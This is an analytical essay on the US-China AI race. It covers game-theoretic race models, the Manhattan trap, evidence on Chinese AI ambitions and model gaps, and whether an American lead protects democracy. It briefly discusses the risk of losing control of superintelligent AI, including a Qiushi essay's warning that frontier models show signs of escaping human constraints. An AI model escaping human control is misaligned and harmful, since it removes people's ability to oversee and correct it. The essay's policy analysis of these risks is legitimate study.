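| Chip controls alone would already cut that chance to 40% | 2 | 4 | Slower |
| Speed raises the chance of catastrophe to 11%, not 10% | 4 | 5 | Slower |
| A Chinese lead would cost 25, not 20 | 5 | 4 | Faster |
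| A careless rival would fill the gap, so the chance of catastrophe is 8% even without American haste | 4 | 2 | Faster |

Building AI fast should be compared with the best alternative, such as chip controls, rather than with doing nothing, as its supporters often do. Anything chip controls would achieve on their own should not count as a benefit of speed. The best argument against the United States slowing down is that a careless rival might take the same risks anyway, in which case American caution would remove less danger than it seems to.

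One percentage point of added risk was enough to change the answer, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. Those figures are for the total risk, but the condition depends on how much risk haste adds, and there is even less evidence about that.

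How bad each outcome would be is partly a matter of values. With the original probabilities, building fast is justified only if catastrophe is less than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some Americans in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". But when the physicist Arthur Compton considered the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to gamble with humanity's survival. Anyone who counts future generations as part of the loss will probably agree with Compton.

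The condition also leaves out the good that advanced AI might do. If it cures diseases, more people die with every year of delay, and a supporter of speed could add those deaths to the harm that building fast avoids. But that would be a reason to hurry even without competition from China, so it doesn't support the claim that the competition justifies speed.

### How rivals bargain away their safety

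The condition takes the added risk as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how that risk arises when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can get ahead by skimping on precautions.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

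The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which none would gain by departing alone. This is easiest to work out when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

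s = μ/(e × n),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. A larger μ means that skill matters more and corner-cutting less, so teams take more precautions. Greater enmity or more teams make them take fewer.

The table applies the model's formulas to cases with μ = 1. It gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
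|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the risk in every column. More surprisingly, it is dangerous for teams to know how capable they and their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak has good reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to take risks to stay ahead. Extra teams usually raise the risk. They can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

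What the model calls enmity corresponds to the fear of a Chinese lead in the argument for speed. The worse each side thinks the other's victory would be, the more safety both give up, so the same fear that makes winning important also makes the race more dangerous. If Washington sees a Chinese victory as no better than a disaster, and Beijing sees an American one the same way, they belong in the model's top row.

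The model's percentages are not estimates for the real world, because it assumes that the first AI is transformative, that every cut in safety increases speed, and that any team taking no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The teams choose their level of safety once, cannot make agreements, and never see an accident that could warn them. The worst rival victory the model allows, at e = 1, is exactly as bad as a disaster.

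Roussel and colleagues remove that last limit. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing is assumed, based on expert surveys, to carry a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the two are almost level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. When catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. In between, either each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, or the leader pauses while the follower races in the hope of overtaking it. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, but the model does not favour a pause in every case. The answer depends on how bad governments believe a loss of control would be, which no model can determine.

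### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman try to avoid the need for such estimates. They accept race supporters' assumptions that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is reckless.

War is the first danger they consider. If China believed that the United States was about to gain the power to disarm it, Chinese leaders might attack American data centres or chip factories, hoping the conflict would stay limited. The United States could avoid this if China failed to see what was at stake, but then China would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres would be too large and use too much electricity to hide. China might also hold back from attacking because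 it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety.

Rendall and colleagues take the danger of war seriously but doubt that war is the most likely result. They argue that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they think an attack would become much more likely if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concludes that restraint would benefit the United States itself, because a preventive war with a near-equal power would be extremely damaging.

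Sarah Kreps argues the other way in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She thinks the danger comes largely from the long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so reaching it sooner could make miscalculation less likely. This is the best reason to think speed might lower the risk of war, but it depends on the uncertainty ending when AGI arrives. Governments could disagree for years afterwards about what the new systems can do in a war.

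The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's too, so the more decisive the advantage AI would give, the worse it would be to lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control would also be more likely. To give one country a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve too fast for rivals to respond, and safety researchers would not have time to respond either.

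Supporters of speed reply that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them, and can use those models as assistants. *Against racing to AGI* responds that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it, so they learn less at every stage. The need for advanced models is therefore a reason to build them eventually, but not to build them faster.

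These dangers and the risk of a coup at home form the trap. A superintelligence powerful enough to justify a race would also be dangerous enough to make racing reckless. Someone can avoid the trap by saying that AI will bring only an ordinary advantage, but an advantage of that size wouldn't justify such a large risk.

The trap does not always hold, because the harm from losing the race and the risk of running it need not rise by the same amount. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it should build. Katzke and Futerman answer that the 20 percent is not fixed, because China faces the same dangers and would also prefer that nobody built it.

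They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, both sides get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that China holds back, then holding back is worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, about 11 percent, so the United States would need only a little trust in China to choose it.

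That result comes from assuming that a lone winner gets only a fifth of what mutual restraint would bring. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world would value winning much more. For such a person, *Against racing to AGI* lists payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for each side under mutual restraint, 2 for each side in a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever China does.

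The paper lowers the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because domination is doubtful. Racing is then no longer the better choice if China holds back, but it is still better than holding back if China races, so any doubt about China's restraint would lead the United States to race. The paper's case against racing therefore also depends on the claim that American restraint, backed by deterrence or an agreement both sides can verify, would make China less likely to race.

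## Is China running the same race, and who gains from saying so?

Whether American restraint could work depends partly on what China wants. Chinese AI companies compete hard with American ones, and their best released model is about three months behind. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. American executives and investors often talk as if it were, and many of them gain when politicians believe them.

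### What China wants from AI

Several leaders of Chinese AI companies want to build AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article sceptical of the race, names the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) among them. The state has shown some interest too. In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, it promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) investment announced by the state-owned Bank of China, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

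The Chinese army also wants AI, and national defence was one of the aims of the 2017 plan. This military demand shows that China is competing for national security, but it is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence, because commanders can want better drones and faster intelligence analysis without wanting superintelligence.

According to Transformer, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through many industries, mainly to boost the economy and ease the country's demographic problems. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country that adopts electricity a few years late still gets most of the benefit, so officials who see AI this way have less reason to care about being first.

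Chinese lab leaders may also mean something different by AGI than their American rivals do. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a single breakthrough. Some prominent scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of computing's Turing Award, argue that true AGI would need a body to interact with the physical world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon.

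Chinese labs also have less to spend. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that Chinese labs must use twice the power to get the same results. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale.

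The shortage of chips and money is a better explanation for what Chinese labs do than for what they want. China could want to win the race and still lack the means to run it. If American chip sales or Chinese chip factories ended the shortage, the same labs might spend as heavily on AGI as OpenAI does.

Outsiders could probably see signs of a state-led race. A national project would need to pool the country's compute, and Transformer found no concerted move to do so. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese labs also give away many of their best models, which would be odd for Beijing to allow if it expected world power to depend on them. However, the travel advice is a step towards secrecy, and labs that publish their models while behind could stop once they caught up.

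The public evidence therefore suggests that China wants to lead in AI but has not organised itself to reach superintelligence first. This evidence comes from fewer independent observers than it seems, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the article in The Wire China and the research behind the Transformer article.

### Official warnings in November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, a report on the Chinese news site ifeng. The government had been working on a general AI law since mid-2023, so the promise to speed up suggests slow progress until then.

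The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further that month in an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the November 2026 LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

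The essay shows that at least some people close to China's leadership now take superintelligence seriously, which weakens one reason for thinking that China is not racing. But the essay treats superintelligence as a danger, and officials who want safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life do not sound willing to put speed above everything else.

Fear of superintelligence can also encourage a race. Many Americans who consider it dangerous conclude that their own country must build it first, and Chinese officials could reason the same way. Beijing benefits if other governments think it is careful, so its statements deserve some of the suspicion people direct at American companies. The standards themselves will be better evidence, especially if they delay a Chinese model that is ready for release.

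### How far behind the Chinese labs are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its owner's service. The best Chinese models are mostly open and the best American ones are closed, so analysts often use the gap between open and closed models to estimate the American lead.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the gap between open-weight and closed models for 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337 on an index of general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to score at least that high, and it had done so 93 days earlier, which put Kimi about three months behind. By 3 December, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368.

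Others have found longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates by that research group, including the one explained by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute published its own estimate in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Measured by | Date | Ability tested | Lag of open-weight models |
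|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

Much of the difference comes from the ability tested. A general index averages many skills, so a model can be close to the frontier overall but far behind in one skill. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Days later, the American and British governments published tests of the model in NIST's *UK AISI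 / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, or the questions can end up in its training data by accident. If this happens more with open models, public tests make them look closer to the frontier than they are.

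The lag also depends on when it is measured, because a model falls another day behind each day until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. Moonshot had offered the model through its own service since 23 October. If Raschka had counted from that date, the lag at release would have been 52 days.

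The gap in points can move even faster. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) wrote that Kimi K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3 on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the model scored 55 at launch, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind again, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American labs had released stronger models in the meantime, although Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests from time to time.

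A gap in points also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. A model 10 points behind the best closed models is five months behind if they gain 2 points a month, but only one month behind if they gain 10. So when progress speeds up, the lead in months can shrink while the difference in ability grows.

All these figures leave out models that the labs have not released. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. American labs have more compute to build such models, so their real lead is probably longer than three months. But a Chinese company or the Chinese army could also have a model that outsiders have never tested.

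### How the race story spread

According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race to China began in 2017, when China published its national plan. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the moment to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. Also in 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete with it. The New Yorker reported that one official later concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

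Companies also used the story to resist regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before release. The site said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

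Others used the race with China to sell their products. Palantir and Scale AI, which supply AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War".

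OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It cited the rivalry to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and weaker copyright limits on training data. Political groups backed by AI firms now use the same argument in election campaigns.

Anthropic and Nvidia both cite the race with China to argue for opposite policies, and each favors the one that would help its business. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, says the United States must restrict chip sales to stay ahead. Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

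Politicians had accepted the premise by 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing that May at which Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both said the United States must beat China. Altman asked them for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The paper argues that talk of an arms race has led politicians to sacrifice regulation at home.

The story probably spread for reasons besides lobbying. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert notes that the claim that China will catch up gets more attention than the complicated truth because it is simple. Transformer also accepts that some of those who repeat the claim believe it.

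Transformer also has an interest in this debate, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The article lists the foundation among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's view of the race, and says the foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. This disclosure makes the account more credible, since the article is criticising its own funder's circle.

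### How talk of a race could start one

In a 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of risks both from an actual AI race and from talk of one, according to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019). Whether or not the race is real, people who believe they are in one may treat precautions as obstacles and stop talking to researchers on the other side.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* argues that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is largely false. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper argues that the real race to AGI is between American companies, and that the fiction is dangerous because China might respond to it by joining the race.

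Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma shows how this could happen. With the payoffs in their example, a country does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above about 11 percent. Suppose Chinese leaders put that chance at 30 percent, so they hold back. If American speeches then convince them that the chance is only 5 percent, they do better by racing. Americans who see China racing will feel that they were right about it.

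American speeches can also change what Chinese leaders think they could win. Officials who compare AI to electricity may reconsider if Americans keep insisting that the first country to reach superintelligence will rule the world.

But talk can start a race only between countries that would otherwise have held back. If leaders on both sides already believed racing was better whatever the other did, they would race even without the speeches.

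There is some evidence that one country's words can affect another's behaviour. American alarm began with a Chinese document. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in 2025, opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out, and a Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark cannot show that policy changed, but it suggests that American talk of a race could weaken the Chinese officials and scientists who favour caution.

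The effect of American rhetoric on China is hard to separate from the effect of American policy. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls provoke China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. If Beijing spends more on AI after losing access to chips, the lost chips are a simpler explanation than American speeches. Better evidence that rhetoric matters would be Chinese leaders citing American ambitions when they loosened safety rules or pooled the labs' compute, or a change in Chinese policy that followed American statements but no new controls.

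The visible record is mixed so far. Nearly two years after President Trump returned to office, Chinese officials were promising more AI regulation. They might have promised it earlier if Washington had talked differently, but nobody can observe that. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) announced a collection of essays on the same danger. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the contributors' argument that the power of the arms-race story depends less on whether it is accurate than on whether it fulfils itself. That is plausible, but it is still a prediction about China.

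### A useful claim can still be true

None of this proves the race story is false. A company that sells burglar alarms may be right that burglaries are rising, but its financial interest is a reason to check the claim and to give its word alone little weight.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing is racing for superintelligence, and then hears an AI executive say that it is. Suppose also that executives would say so with 90 percent probability if it were true and 80 percent if it were false. The new estimate is

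(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33 percent,

which is barely higher than before. If a speaker with nothing to gain would make the claim with only 20 percent probability when it was false, the estimate would rise to 66 percent.

Some people who take the race seriously have no AI to sell. In a working paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He is not promoting the industry, since he stresses how little regulation restrains either race. People who deny the race can also have interests. Chinese companies would gain if Washington relaxed its chip controls, and researchers who want the two countries to cooperate have a reason to emphasise signs that China is willing.

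The American government's behaviour does not fit either side neatly. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which suggests it has not consistently acted as if it were racing for superintelligence. Some of its officials do not expect AGI soon and mainly want to spread American technology.

Some claims made about China since 2017 have held up better than others. People who warned that Chinese labs could come close to American ones were right, as Kimi and DeepSeek have shown. But nine years after Altman told intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", there is still no public evidence that one exists. A company can build an excellent model to win customers, so the success of the Chinese labs does not prove that there is such a project, though American politicians often treat it as proof.

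## Is winning meant to protect democracy?

Supporters of an American lead often justify it as a defence of democracy. They fear that AI will let a government control a whole population with only a few people's help, and give one country's army an advantage others cannot match. They argue that democracies must therefore build the most powerful AI before an autocracy does.

The argument combines three aims: defending democracies against attack, protecting citizens from their own government, and spreading democratic norms abroad. A lead over China could do a lot for defence. It would do less to spread norms, and by itself it would not stop an elected government from turning AI on its own citizens.

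### Altman's two futures and Amodei's coalition

*Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) quotes an article that Altman published in the Washington Post that July. Altman argued that either the United States and its allies will spread AI and its benefits around the world, or authoritarian governments will use AI to keep and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He warned that an authoritarian government with the lead in AI could make companies in America and elsewhere hand over their users' data, and could build new cyberweapons. He wanted an American-led coalition to tighten security to keep its lead, build far more data centres and power plants, set rules on exports and foreign investment, and help establish international norms for AI.

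Altman credited the existing lead to a political system that lets companies, entrepreneurs and academics build things. He therefore seems to have used "democratic AI" to mean AI from democratic countries, whether or not voters control it. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* describes an undertone in his article that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

Three months later Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, made a longer and less confident case. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy or peace, since it also makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure AI's supply chain, build quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would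 use military superiority to apply pressure, and would offer other countries a share in AI's benefits, much as the United States offered them civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same deal than continuing to compete. Amodei called the result he hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

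The physicist Max Tegmark rejected the plan in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that it would harm American security, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The most detailed version of the argument is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper the company released on 14 May 2026. Anthropic argues that autocrats have always needed human enforcers, which has limited how far they could go, and that powerful AI could do the enforcers' work. It points to the facial recognition and other surveillance that Chinese security agencies already use in Xinjiang.

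Anthropic also fears a shift in military power. It cites its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. The company argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: who has the most capable models, who uses AI most effectively at home, whose AI the rest of the world runs on, and who stays politically stable as AI changes the economy. It considers model capability the most important, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. It mentions political stability but doesn't analyse it, although mass unemployment could damage a democracy even without Chinese interference.

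The paper then describes two possible versions of 2028.

| | Commanding American lead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best models | 12–24 months and growing | A few months |
| Chinese access to chips | Smugglers increasingly fail, and Chinese chipmakers remain years behind | Labs smuggle American chips, buy them legally or rent them abroad |
| Use of AI in China | China waits until 2029 or 2030 to match the American models of 2028 | Faster adoption outweighs slightly weaker models |
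| World market | Chinese firms sell mainly to a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Cybersecurity | Democracies keep out more Chinese hackers | Chinese hackers get into critical systems in most countries |

In December 2026 the best released Chinese model was about three months behind, which is much closer to the neck-and-neck scenario. Anthropic recommends three kinds of policy to change that:

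- **Chips.** The government should stop smuggling, tighten controls on chip-making equipment, and close a gap in the law. Export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so Chinese companies can train models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.
- **Distillation.** Congress should make clear that large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts is illegal. The government should punish the labs that do it and help American labs share information about it.
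- **Exports.** The administration should promote American AI abroad, so that other countries build on it and not on Chinese technology.

Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, Chinese labs with an eleventh of the compute would be about 21 months behind (log 11 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years), which is roughly consistent with Anthropic's target. But Anthropic also expects AI to speed up AI research. If efficiency improved sixteenfold each year, the same compute advantage would give a lead of only about 10 months.

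Anthropic warns against calling the competition a race, because the word falsely suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest over who shapes the rules. Yet it also writes of a chance to "lock in" the lead before a window closes. Its reason is that an advantage in compute compounds, since labs with more chips can run more experiments and will have better AI to help design the next models. If that is right, a country could fall too far behind to catch up, which would be much like losing a race.

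Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticises the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He thinks Anthropic presents a false choice, because China could keep pace in AI without authoritarian repression spreading around the world. He also mocks the deadline, because people have been telling him since 2017, when he began working on AI governance, that AGI is two years away. That record is a good reason to distrust exact dates, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress. As Amodei pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, models that could barely write a line of code four years earlier now write most of the code at major AI companies.

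Anthropic adds that a close race would make companies less careful and governments less willing to regulate. The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman partly supports this, because a leader who knows its rivals' abilities takes more care when its lead is larger. Anthropic also supports safety talks with China but expects them to go better if the United States is far ahead. Ding doubts that a large lead is safer, and warns that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation Anthropic says it wants. A lead over China would also not stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from racing one another.

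### Defending democracies against attack

Defence depends on relative strength, so a lead could matter a great deal here. In his June essay, Amodei compared a country without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. However, Anthropic is aiming for a lead of only one to two years, and the lead in December was shorter than that.

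A better model also has to reach the armed forces before it can protect anyone. Anthropic expects a government to deploy new capabilities within weeks. Ding found that armies took decades to adapt to electricity, and that it mainly affected transport, communications and logistics rather than producing dramatic new weapons. AI may spread faster, particularly in cyberattacks, which need no new factories. But for drones and other hardware, Ding's evidence seriously weakens the claim that a few months' lead would decide a war.

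Pursuing a lead could also provoke the attack it is meant to deter, as Katzke and Futerman warned. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) cites a report in which FP Analytics says China might also move against Taiwan. Anthropic expects an overwhelming lead to deter aggression, but the lead can't do that until it exists.

This aim is hard to defend when one democracy threatens another. If the leading democracy demanded territory from a smaller one, the AI that was supposed to protect both would leave the smaller country helpless. An article in Current Affairs, an American political magazine, objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, although the United States had itself just invaded a sovereign country.

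Amodei's June plan would have coalition members share chips and defend one another, which would leave the smaller country better armed than American protection alone would. But the plan deals with outside adversaries and has no remedy if the strongest member becomes the threat. Established democracies have rarely fought each other, so an attack by an autocracy is still the greater danger for most of them, but the case shows that allies need some AI of their own.

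### Protecting citizens from their own government

A government can use AI to repress its citizens without having the best AI. To read their messages, it needs only a model good enough for the task, and a better foreign model makes little difference to those citizens.

For people in China, an American lead mostly delays when their government gets more capable models. Even in Anthropic's better scenario, Beijing would match the American models of 2028 a year or two later. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepted that several powers could each repress their own people even if none could conquer the others. Chip controls might help more than the lead itself, because analysing the conversations of a billion people takes many chips however good the model is.

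If the US leads in AI, Americans' own government will have the better tools. In the January essay, Amodei listed four that worried him: fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda, and AI advice on how to gain and use power. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including by implication his own. He wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considered mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home entirely illegitimate, but thought autonomous weapons and strategic advice could have legitimate uses, though only with strict safeguards.

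An elected government could now, openly and with majority support, record everything people say in public places and use AI to work out who is loyal to it. Amodei thinks the recording would probably not violate the US Constitution. In the past, people were protected even where the law did not protect them, because nobody could have sorted through so much speech. A lead over China would only make such a system work better. More broadly, *From Democracies to Autocracies* found authoritarian practices building up gradually within democratic institutions, with help from private companies.

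An elected leader who wants to escape checks is even harder to stop. Soldiers and officials can refuse unlawful orders, which is one reason coups fail. But a few people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. In June, Amodei proposed several laws to address these dangers.

| Danger | Amodei's safeguard | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons obey unlawful orders | Weapons must answer to courts, legislation and senior officers, perhaps with a legal panel or judges holding an off switch | The leader may choose who sits on the panel |
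| A government uses autonomous weapons on its own people | A ban on domestic use, including by police | Officials who depend on the leader may not enforce it |
| Agencies buy personal data in bulk and analyse it with AI | A law to close this loophole | Agencies could still analyse what they record themselves |
| The state has better AI than a citizen it takes to court | A right to AI at least as capable as the state's | Someone under secret surveillance would not know to use it |

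These safeguards would make abuse harder, especially if they were in place before a leader wanted to break them. Amodei accepts that some older protections are already eroding in some democracies, so new ones could erode too. Congress could pass all of the new safeguards whether or not the United States led in AI. The best argument that citizens also need the United States to lead is that domestic laws would give them little protection if a foreign autocracy could dictate terms to the country.

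### Spreading democratic norms

Anthropic argues that the political system in which the best AI is developed will shape the rules for using it. In its better scenario, the world's leading models reflect democratic values and make it harder for autocracies to violate people's rights.

The hard case is an autocracy that buys American AI. Amodei ranks undemocratic countries with large data centres third among the threats he lists, and companies from democracies often help build those centres. He worries that such a government could seize the computers and run powerful AI for its own ends. Under a policy of exporting as much American AI as possible, the same data centre would be a success. The supplier might refuse some requests or cut off the service, but the sale by itself would not make the buyer more democratic.

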